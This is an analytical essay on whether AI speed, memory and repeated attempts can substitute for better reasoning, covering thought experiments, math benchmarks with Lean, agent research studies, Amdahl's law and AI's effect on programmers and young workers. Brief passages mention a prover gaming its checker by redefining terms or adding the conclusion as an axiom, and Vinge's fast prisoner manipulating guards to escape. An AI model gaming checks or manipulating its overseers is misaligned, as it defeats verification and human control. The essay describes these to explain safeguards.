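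Current language models don't fully fit any of these descriptions. They write far faster than people, but a speed superintelligence would have to do everything a typical human mind can, including learning on the job. The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun worked somewhat like a collective superintelligence, but only on one kind of task.

The post uses an internet search for a fact to show how working faster differs from adding people. A person who worked ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once might finish only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can also do the parts of a divided task one after another, without the communication a group needs. The post therefore suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well.

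Larger groups don't always achieve proportionally more. One commenter on the post estimates that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Another, who worked on graphene, replies that the early experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. The estimate is rough because it depends on lists of "significant" advances, which may include only a limited number of names per generation.

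### The argument that speed is enough

Bostrom's three forms differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each can do by itself. But he argues that their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind of human quality, for example, could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one.

A bolder argument is that speed and memory can directly replace better thinking. The first premise is that thinking is computation, so a brilliant mind solves a problem through a long series of simple steps. Some philosophers deny this, but most AI researchers take it for granted. The second premise is that a weaker mind can carry out simple steps too, if it has written instructions and enough paper. A patient clerk could run a chess program by hand and would eventually play the program's moves. The third premise is that a fast enough machine with enough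 storage could finish all the steps while the answer is still useful. If all three are true, a mediocre mind with enough speed and memory can produce whatever a better one can.

The weakness is that somebody has to supply the written instructions. The essayist Gwern makes a related point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks. It is also unclear how an ant could have learned to use them.

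Without instructions, the weaker mind has to search for a solution, and speed helps blind search very little. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,000. If a machine that tried every text in order became a million times faster, it could search texts only about 1.3 tokens longer in the same time. Speed helps a system much more if it already produces good candidates fairly often and can identify them.

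### A fast dog, a vast table and a perfect memory

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge doubts that those years would produce any human insight.

Vinge thinks the same speed would greatly help a human mind. In his example, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards could spend years of his own time working out "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge calls such a mind "weakly superhuman" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human mind.

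Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed shows that extra time is of little use to a mind that lacks the necessary abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities are necessary. One of them is plausibly the ability to record a partial result and build on it later, which language models can do and dogs cannot. Vinge allows that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. His example is therefore a poor guide to a system that reasons somewhat worse than an expert but can read, take notes and test its ideas.

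In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that relies on memory alone. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would talk as well as its programmers, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

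Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a table, shows that a large enough memory could in principle replace reasoning for a user who wants only answers. But nobody could build the table. English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, plausible exchanges of 300 characters (about 60 words), and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine has to store patterns that each cover many conversations. Block's example leaves open whether using such patterns can amount to reasoning, because his machine doesn't use them.

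Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious* (1942) is about a young man who remembers everything after a fall from a horse. He can reconstruct an entire day, but doing so takes an entire day. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes is not very capable of thought, because thinking requires ignoring differences.

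The story of Funes somewhat resembles the experiments in which small language models began to generalise once their training data exceeded their memory capacity. But the story is fiction, and not entirely consistent. Funes learns Latin and three modern languages without effort, which would be hard for someone who could not generalise. A machine can also keep exact records in a database and general patterns in its parameters, and it can search a day's records in much less than a day. Perfect recall may not produce general ideas, but the story does not prove that it prevents them.

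### Many attempts at one problem

The best case for substituting speed for reasoning is a system that generates many candidate answers and checks them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt. Over 300 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is about 95%. If each attempt takes a minute, one copy would need five hours to make them all, while 300 copies working at once would need one minute.

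If each independent attempt at a task has a small probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. Within this range, a model with a tenth of that probability per attempt needs ten times as many attempts, so it can make up for its weaker reasoning by working ten times as fast.

But p can be zero, or too small for repeated attempts to help. A problem might require 20 insights in a row, each of which the model has a 10% chance of finding. The chance of finding them all in one attempt is 10⁻²⁰, and no computer could make enough attempts to overcome that. But if the system could check each insight before looking for the next, it would need about ten tries per insight, or 200 in all. A reliable way to check partial results can therefore help more than an enormous increase in speed.

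Attempts may also fail on the same problems, because copies of one model share the same training and weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem would solve only about 50% of them, rather than the 95% expected if every problem had a 1% chance per attempt, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

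### Why checking matters so much

A correct answer is useful only if someone can find it among the wrong ones. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers, 100 of them right, and a checker correctly judges 99% of the right answers and 99% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 99 of the 100 right answers but also 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

The same checker does much worse when good candidates are rarer:

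| Right candidates among 10,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

Weaker reasoning therefore makes accurate checking more important. For most accepted answers to be right, the checker has to pass wrong answers less often than the system produces right ones. A second check could help if its errors were independent of the first's. In the example with 100 right candidates, it would leave about 98 right answers and one wrong answer. A copy of the same model may not be independent in this way, since it may miss the same mistakes.

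### Chess and formal proof

Checking takes little computation in chess because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, it could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, that is enough to look at every continuation for nearly seven moves, counting each side's moves separately. Good pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision, can roughly double this depth.

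Making a chess computer 100 times as fast would let it see only about 1.3 moves further ahead if it examined every possible line of play. Deep Blue also had to judge positions long before the end of the game, using a formula that its developers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Its victory shows that search can beat better human judgement when a program has a reasonable way to score positions. Leela Chess Zero examines far fewer positions but judges each with a neural network, so better judgement can also make up for less speed.

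A program called Lean can check a mathematical proof if every step is written in its formal language. It accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones or from accepted axioms. The check is very reliable and requires no judgement, so an AI system can make many attempts without a mathematician having to read them.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, before any had been peer reviewed. A mathematician still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

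A system that produces many attempts may also find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with software that requires the exact statement of the conjecture, permits only Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the proof in isolation from the AI system.

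Writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than checking it. An OpenAI model took 18 pages to disprove a well-known conjecture about distances between points, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra work came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model may therefore find a correct proof but fail a Lean test because it cannot formalise the proof within its budget.

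### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures because they were interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

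GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Since the budgets were the same, speed alone cannot explain Astra's lead. But the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of formalising proofs, and because each model had only one attempt at each problem, it could have failed some that it would occasionally solve.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. They report that it solved five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

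| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Repeated attempts clearly helped with problems 548 and 571, where two of three attempts failed. They made no difference on the rest, since Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved the other 56. If every attempt had the same chance of success, these results would imply a rate of about 7%, and the chance of solving a given problem six times out of six would be less than one in six million. The chance of success must therefore vary greatly between problems, as in the earlier example where half of them were impossible.

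Astra may still be able to solve the remaining problems despite its 172 failures. Those failures make an average success rate above about 1.7% per attempt unlikely, but some problems could have a much higher rate, since each got only two to five attempts. Even if the chance of solving a problem were 1% per attempt, at least one of 300 attempts would probably succeed, though at $300 each they would cost $90,000.

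Problem 1 is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection of them has a different sum. The first n powers of two meet this condition, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős, who had worked on the question since 1931, conjectured that the largest number could not be smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by constructing sets that improve on powers of two by more than any fixed factor. Repeated successes are not always separate discoveries. Astra's two successful attempts at this problem used essentially the same argument, while its four proofs of problem 126 contained three different ones, according to an initial reading.

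On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, consisting of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI's count is independent recognition of a small part of the collection. The Lean proofs can establish that many other formal statements are true, but mathematicians still have to check what the statements mean, and reading so many papers at once is a lot of work for reviewers.

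The number of published results also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, what those attempts cost and how much people helped. A system that solved 700 problems out of 1,000 would have a success rate 100 times that of one that solved 700 out of 100,000.

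People can mistake a computer's memory for reasoning. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions in the literature, not new proofs. The search was still useful, because the Erdős problems website had listed the problems as open.

The newer results are harder to attribute to speed and memory alone. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Its techniques helped solve other problems within days. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, says the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Speed and reliable checking have helped, but current models also propose much better ideas than older ones did.

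Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the August results but said that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited synthetic practice. Cancer research and military strategy offer neither. Even in mathematics, solving a list of conjectures is only part of the work, because people have already chosen the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement than to prove it.

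### Research that is hard to check

RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering problems, covers the part of AI research that can be scored automatically, not the questions that take experts days to judge. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues, the top AI agents (systems that act through tools) scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. This is probably because the agents quickly found easy improvements, while people learned more from the extra time.

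Agents have improved considerably since then. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three projects from 2026 in which agents reportedly outperformed human experts. The agents trained small language models faster, used weaker models to train stronger ones, and improved the software that runs automated experiments. In all three, a program could score each attempt, so the agents could try many changes and keep the best.

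To test research without such a score, Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, which nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected to stop them. But both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The reviewers found the choice of experiments hard to justify and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

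More speed would not have fixed this, because the agents didn't use all the time and money they had. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. One planned to explore for up to 48 hours and try three methods, but it settled on its approach after five hours, having quickly tested only one. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

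The agents had their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues see a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that AI may judge research better than it produces it, and suggest that developers could use a reliable reviewer to train better AI researchers. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

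Human review is also an unreliable check. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A system can exploit this by submitting many papers. If reviewers wrongly accepted one poor paper in 20 and judged each independently, the formula for repeated attempts shows that a developer who submitted 60 poor papers would have a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted.

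The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had almost all the same problems, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. Newer models might do better. If agents produced papers that the original authors accepted, the case for judgement being the obstacle would be weaker, especially if the agents had succeeded through more attempts rather than a better model.

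### How much a speed-up is worth

Gwern argues that sceptics underrate the value of speed. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, he considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which people live through a year while one day passes outside. He finds surprisingly few uses for it. The occupants age a year, cannot communicate with anyone and have only the equipment they brought. Researchers could waste months on a mistake that an outsider would have noticed.

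A digital copy of a human brain running 365 times as fast would avoid most of these drawbacks. It would not age, it could use the internet, and it could switch to another task while it waited. Gwern thinks that people who dismiss fast machine minds are picturing someone locked in the room. Isolation and ageing are indeed poor reasons to dismiss machine speed. But the copy in his example already has human-level reasoning, so the example doesn't show whether speed can make up for weaker reasoning.

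Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* also answers sceptics who claim that problems become harder so quickly that extra ability or computing power brings little benefit. It quotes Ramez Naam, who applies this argument to the design of AI itself. He argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are. The new machine would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it.

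Gwern replies that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power, while a capable system could obtain more. Problems that are extremely hard to solve exactly may also have good approximate solutions. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is such a problem, but a program found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. People can also make a task easier, as when they put barcodes on a warehouse floor to help robots find their way. These replies show that mathematical difficulty alone does not limit machines to small gains, but not how large the gains will be in any particular field.

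A stronger reply to the case for speed is that experiments and data often limit how fast work can go. Gwern concedes much of this. Nobody could run a clinical trial on outside patients from inside the chamber, and programmers who emerged with a year's worth of new features would still have to test them with real users. A connection to the outside world doesn't remove the wait, since a web page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes to a mind running 365 times as fast.

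A machine can work on something else while it waits for patients to recover, but it can't make them recover sooner. More thought also can't settle a question when several explanations fit the existing data equally well and only a new measurement would distinguish them. Mathematics has few such delays, and the small AI models in automated experiments can often be trained in minutes or hours. In medicine, a fast system may be most useful for choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. This requires the judgement that the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked. When the experiments can't go faster, Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much time a faster machine can save.

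## Why faster work does not bring equally faster results

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. Let f be the share of the original time that goes to the faster part, and let s be how many times as fast that part becomes. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a market report takes 100 hours, and a machine can do the writing 50 times as fast as a person. If writing took 50 of those hours, it now takes one. The interviews, meetings and approvals still take 50 hours, so the report takes 51 hours, which is only about twice as fast. If writing took 90 of the hours, it now takes 1.8 and the other work still takes 10, so the report takes 11.8 hours, which is about 8.5 times as fast.

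| Share of the time that speeds up | Overall gain if that part is 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

Once the machine is fast, making it faster saves little time. In the first example, a machine that wrote 500 times as fast as a person would save only another 54 minutes. The interviews, meetings and approvals used to take half the total time and now take 98%, so cancelling a few meetings would save more time than any improvement to the machine.

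The law also assumes that the faster part creates no new work. If someone has to spend 20 hours checking what the machine wrote, the first report takes 71 hours and the gain falls to 1.4. With more than 49 hours of checking, the report would take longer than before.

### Redesigning the process

People can raise f by changing how they work. A software team might use automated tests instead of having a person try out every feature, because a faster computer can finish those tests sooner. The port of Bun took only 11 days partly because such tests already existed.

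Redesigning a workplace around a new machine can take much longer than buying the machine. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The larger gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

Like experiments that take a fixed time, some legal and administrative steps are hard to redesign. A law may require a month's notice before a decision takes effect. An approval may exist to make a particular person responsible for the result, so a machine could prepare the decision, but that person would still have to sign it.

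Workers can also start another project while they wait. Amdahl's law still limits how soon each project finishes, but total output then depends on the slowest stage. If a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 120, tripling the writing speed raises its finished work by only 20% and adds 180 changes to the review backlog each week.

### What happened when programmers worked faster

Software is a good place to look for these effects because programmers' tools record most stages of the work. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits for review as a pull request. If a reviewer accepts the pull request, the changes become part of the program. From time to time, the team packages the program as a release for users.

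*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their accepted pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could measure how each developer's output changed after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

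The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also includes the effects of other changes at the company. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and grew with use. Two other statistical methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows over time, but acknowledge that its size is uncertain.

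The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit what developers could spend on AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. In code the company started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer code.

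The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

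The company raised f in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that machines speed up, by moving code review from people to AI. This was an improvement only if the AI reviewers catch the mistakes that people used to catch. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but the study did not measure outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

It also did not track the changes through to the customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured more of the process, using data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. They added up the effects of three generations of tools: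 software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. On four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use, measured by ratings or downloads, during the first three months after launch. The share of new apps with almost no users increased. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data are not enough to tell which.

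The two studies are compatible. The doubling in the company study and the 2.5-fold rise on GitHub are both increases in pull requests, which come in the middle of the process, while the 30% rise is in releases, which come at the end. The 30% figure could be too low if each release now contains more, and the data mostly leave out software that companies write for their own use. Still, lines of code are clearly a poor guide to how much useful software AI has added.

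Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people's effort limits the value of what AI produces. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. If the two had equal weight, the output of a stage would be:

((a⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here a is the amount of work arriving from the stage before and h is the human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. The formula is the same one used to penalise uneven test scores, with p = −3. Doubling a raises the output by 21%, and an infinite a raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any such model with an elasticity of substitution below 1 puts a ceiling on the output as a grows, as Amdahl's law does.

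The model fits the figures but does not prove that limited human effort is the obstacle. The same pattern would appear if much of the extra code were not worth releasing. Researchers could test this by adding reviewers and seeing whether releases rise.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used data from before the newest agents. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but had raised programmers' quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. The share of a job that AI does is therefore not a measure of how much it increases output.

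### How a narrow advantage changes the demand for workers

A machine can reduce the need for workers without shortening a project. If a lawsuit takes a year because of the court's timetable, software that reads the documents in an hour won't make the trial start sooner, but the law firm may no longer need the junior lawyers who used to read them.

Junior jobs are vulnerable when they consist mostly of tasks that a machine does well. A machine could do most of a junior lawyer's work without having a senior lawyer's judgement. In other jobs it may take over only part of the work, but if that part took half of everyone's time, five people could do what ten did before.

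Whether a firm employs fewer people depends on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Suppose workers become g times as productive and the firm cuts its price to 1/g of what it was. If demand has a constant price elasticity of e, the firm sells gᵉ times as much and needs gᵉ⁻¹ times as many workers. When productivity doubles, the firm needs 29% fewer workers if e is 0.5, the same number if e is 1, and 41% more if e is 1.5.

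*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the last case the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. The paradox is most likely where many people want a service but can't afford it, as with legal advice. It is less likely for services like preparing annual accounts, since a company needs only one set a year at any price.

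Higher demand may not help the people whose tasks the machine took over. If code becomes cheap to produce and review becomes the bottleneck, a company may need more experienced reviewers and fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI replaces written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, and makes knowledge gained through experience more valuable. A firm that hires no beginners saves money now but will eventually run short of experienced people, unless it can recruit them from firms that trained beginners.

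### The dispute over young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such effects in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Most of this gap came from reduced hiring rather than from workers losing their jobs.

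Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do a task for them rather than help them do it. We would expect both findings if AI were replacing beginners. The gap has also widened since July 2025, when it was 15%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless present these results as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, though this could be because AI affects educated work most. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys.

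Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the share of new hires who are at the start of their careers. The two are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are usually desk jobs, and so are the jobs most exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. It concluded that the fall has more to do with remote work than with AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

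Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work is a plausible cause, since managers may find it harder to train and supervise beginners at a distance. Federal Reserve researchers found that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

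Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they account for remote work. They also find that exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and fell below it afterwards. Their argument that remote work doesn't predict the difference between age groups is unconvincing, because beginners have the most to lose from distant supervision. The link to how people use Claude is harder to explain by remote work.

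Both explanations may be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, well-documented tasks, which AI could then take over. In that case, remote work would have been the redesign that raised f. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) suggests that disrupted schooling during the pandemic may also have left recent graduates less prepared for work.

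Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when firms were using AI much more widely. They used the monthly government survey behind the official American unemployment rate to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the recent graduates was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. This was within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* gives for summers since 2022.

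Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to either comparison group, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But the survey reaches relatively few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment and jobs suited to remote work.

Their result also doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a move from exposed jobs to other work would produce the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found without raising unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), about 42% of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, typically in jobs that don't require a degree.

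NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that spent the most on AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This counts against the simple view that buying AI means hiring fewer beginners. But it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because firms that are already growing have more money for both software and staff.

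None of these studies isolates memory or speed as the cause. Exposure measures record whether a language model could help with a task, but not whether that help would come from its knowledge, speed or reasoning. The declines in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge are consistent with an advantage in memory, but they could also reflect newer models' better reasoning about the same material. A better test would follow similar teams given the same model at different speeds, or with and without access to the same records.

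### Whether adoption sets the pace

Bottlenecks of this kind are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. Their normal technologies also include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

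Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three activities that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. A new model can therefore be far better than the last one while most hospitals and banks work as they did before. On this view, faster invention has a limited effect, as faster writing does under Amdahl's law, because adoption still takes time.

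The case is strongest for tasks where mistakes can do serious harm. A company can try an AI system on advertising copy tomorrow, but a hospital first has to check whether the system is safe, decide who is responsible for its errors and train its staff. The programming studies also support the case. Even at a company with unlimited AI budgets and a target set by its leaders, the doubling took ten months, and the older code hardly benefited.

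One reply is that people are adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, nearly double the share who used a personal computer three years after its introduction, according to figures cited by Margondai and colleagues. By late 2025, 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. By 2026, more than 70% of software developers used it every day, according to a survey cited by He and colleagues. TechRadar reports that median AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025.

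These figures measure how many people use a technology more than how much it has changed their work. Opening a free website is much easier than buying a computer was in the early 1980s, and someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that AI has gained users quickly and still expect slow change in how organisations work.

A more serious reply is that capable AI systems could do much of the work of adoption. Electricity could not rewire a factory, but a language model can connect old databases, write missing tests and explain a new system to the staff. Better models would then remove the bottlenecks as well as speed up the other steps, so the pace of adoption would depend largely on capability. The software company switched to automated review within months, which shows that an organisation can automate a human step quickly when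 it wants to. But people decided to make that switch, and nobody outside the company had to approve it.

The two views lead to different predictions about medicine, banking and government. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades would look too long if organisations in those fields let AI systems make important decisions with little supervision soon after the systems became good enough, and if the organisations' output rose to match. The estimate would look about right if models kept improving for years while those organisations used them mainly for drafts and summaries.

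## When volume and pace exceed what people can handle

An organisation that takes years to adopt AI still has to deal with people who already use it. A journal whose editors have never used a language model still receives papers written with one, and a bank with twenty-year-old software may face attackers who have the newest software. Slow adoption may therefore limit the benefits of faster machines more than it limits the harm.

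Some people expect serious disruption without general intelligence because many institutions depend on limits to how much people can do and how fast. A good job application takes an evening to write, so employers receive a manageable number, mostly from people who want the job. Breaking into a company's network takes days, so the company has some time to notice. A machine with an advantage in only a few abilities can easily remove such limits. If volume and pace grow faster than institutions can adapt, the institutions will work badly, even if every machine involved is less intelligent than the people who run those institutions.

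The argument fails for institutions that don't depend on the limit or that can adapt in time. Both conditions have to be checked case by case.

### Effort as a signal

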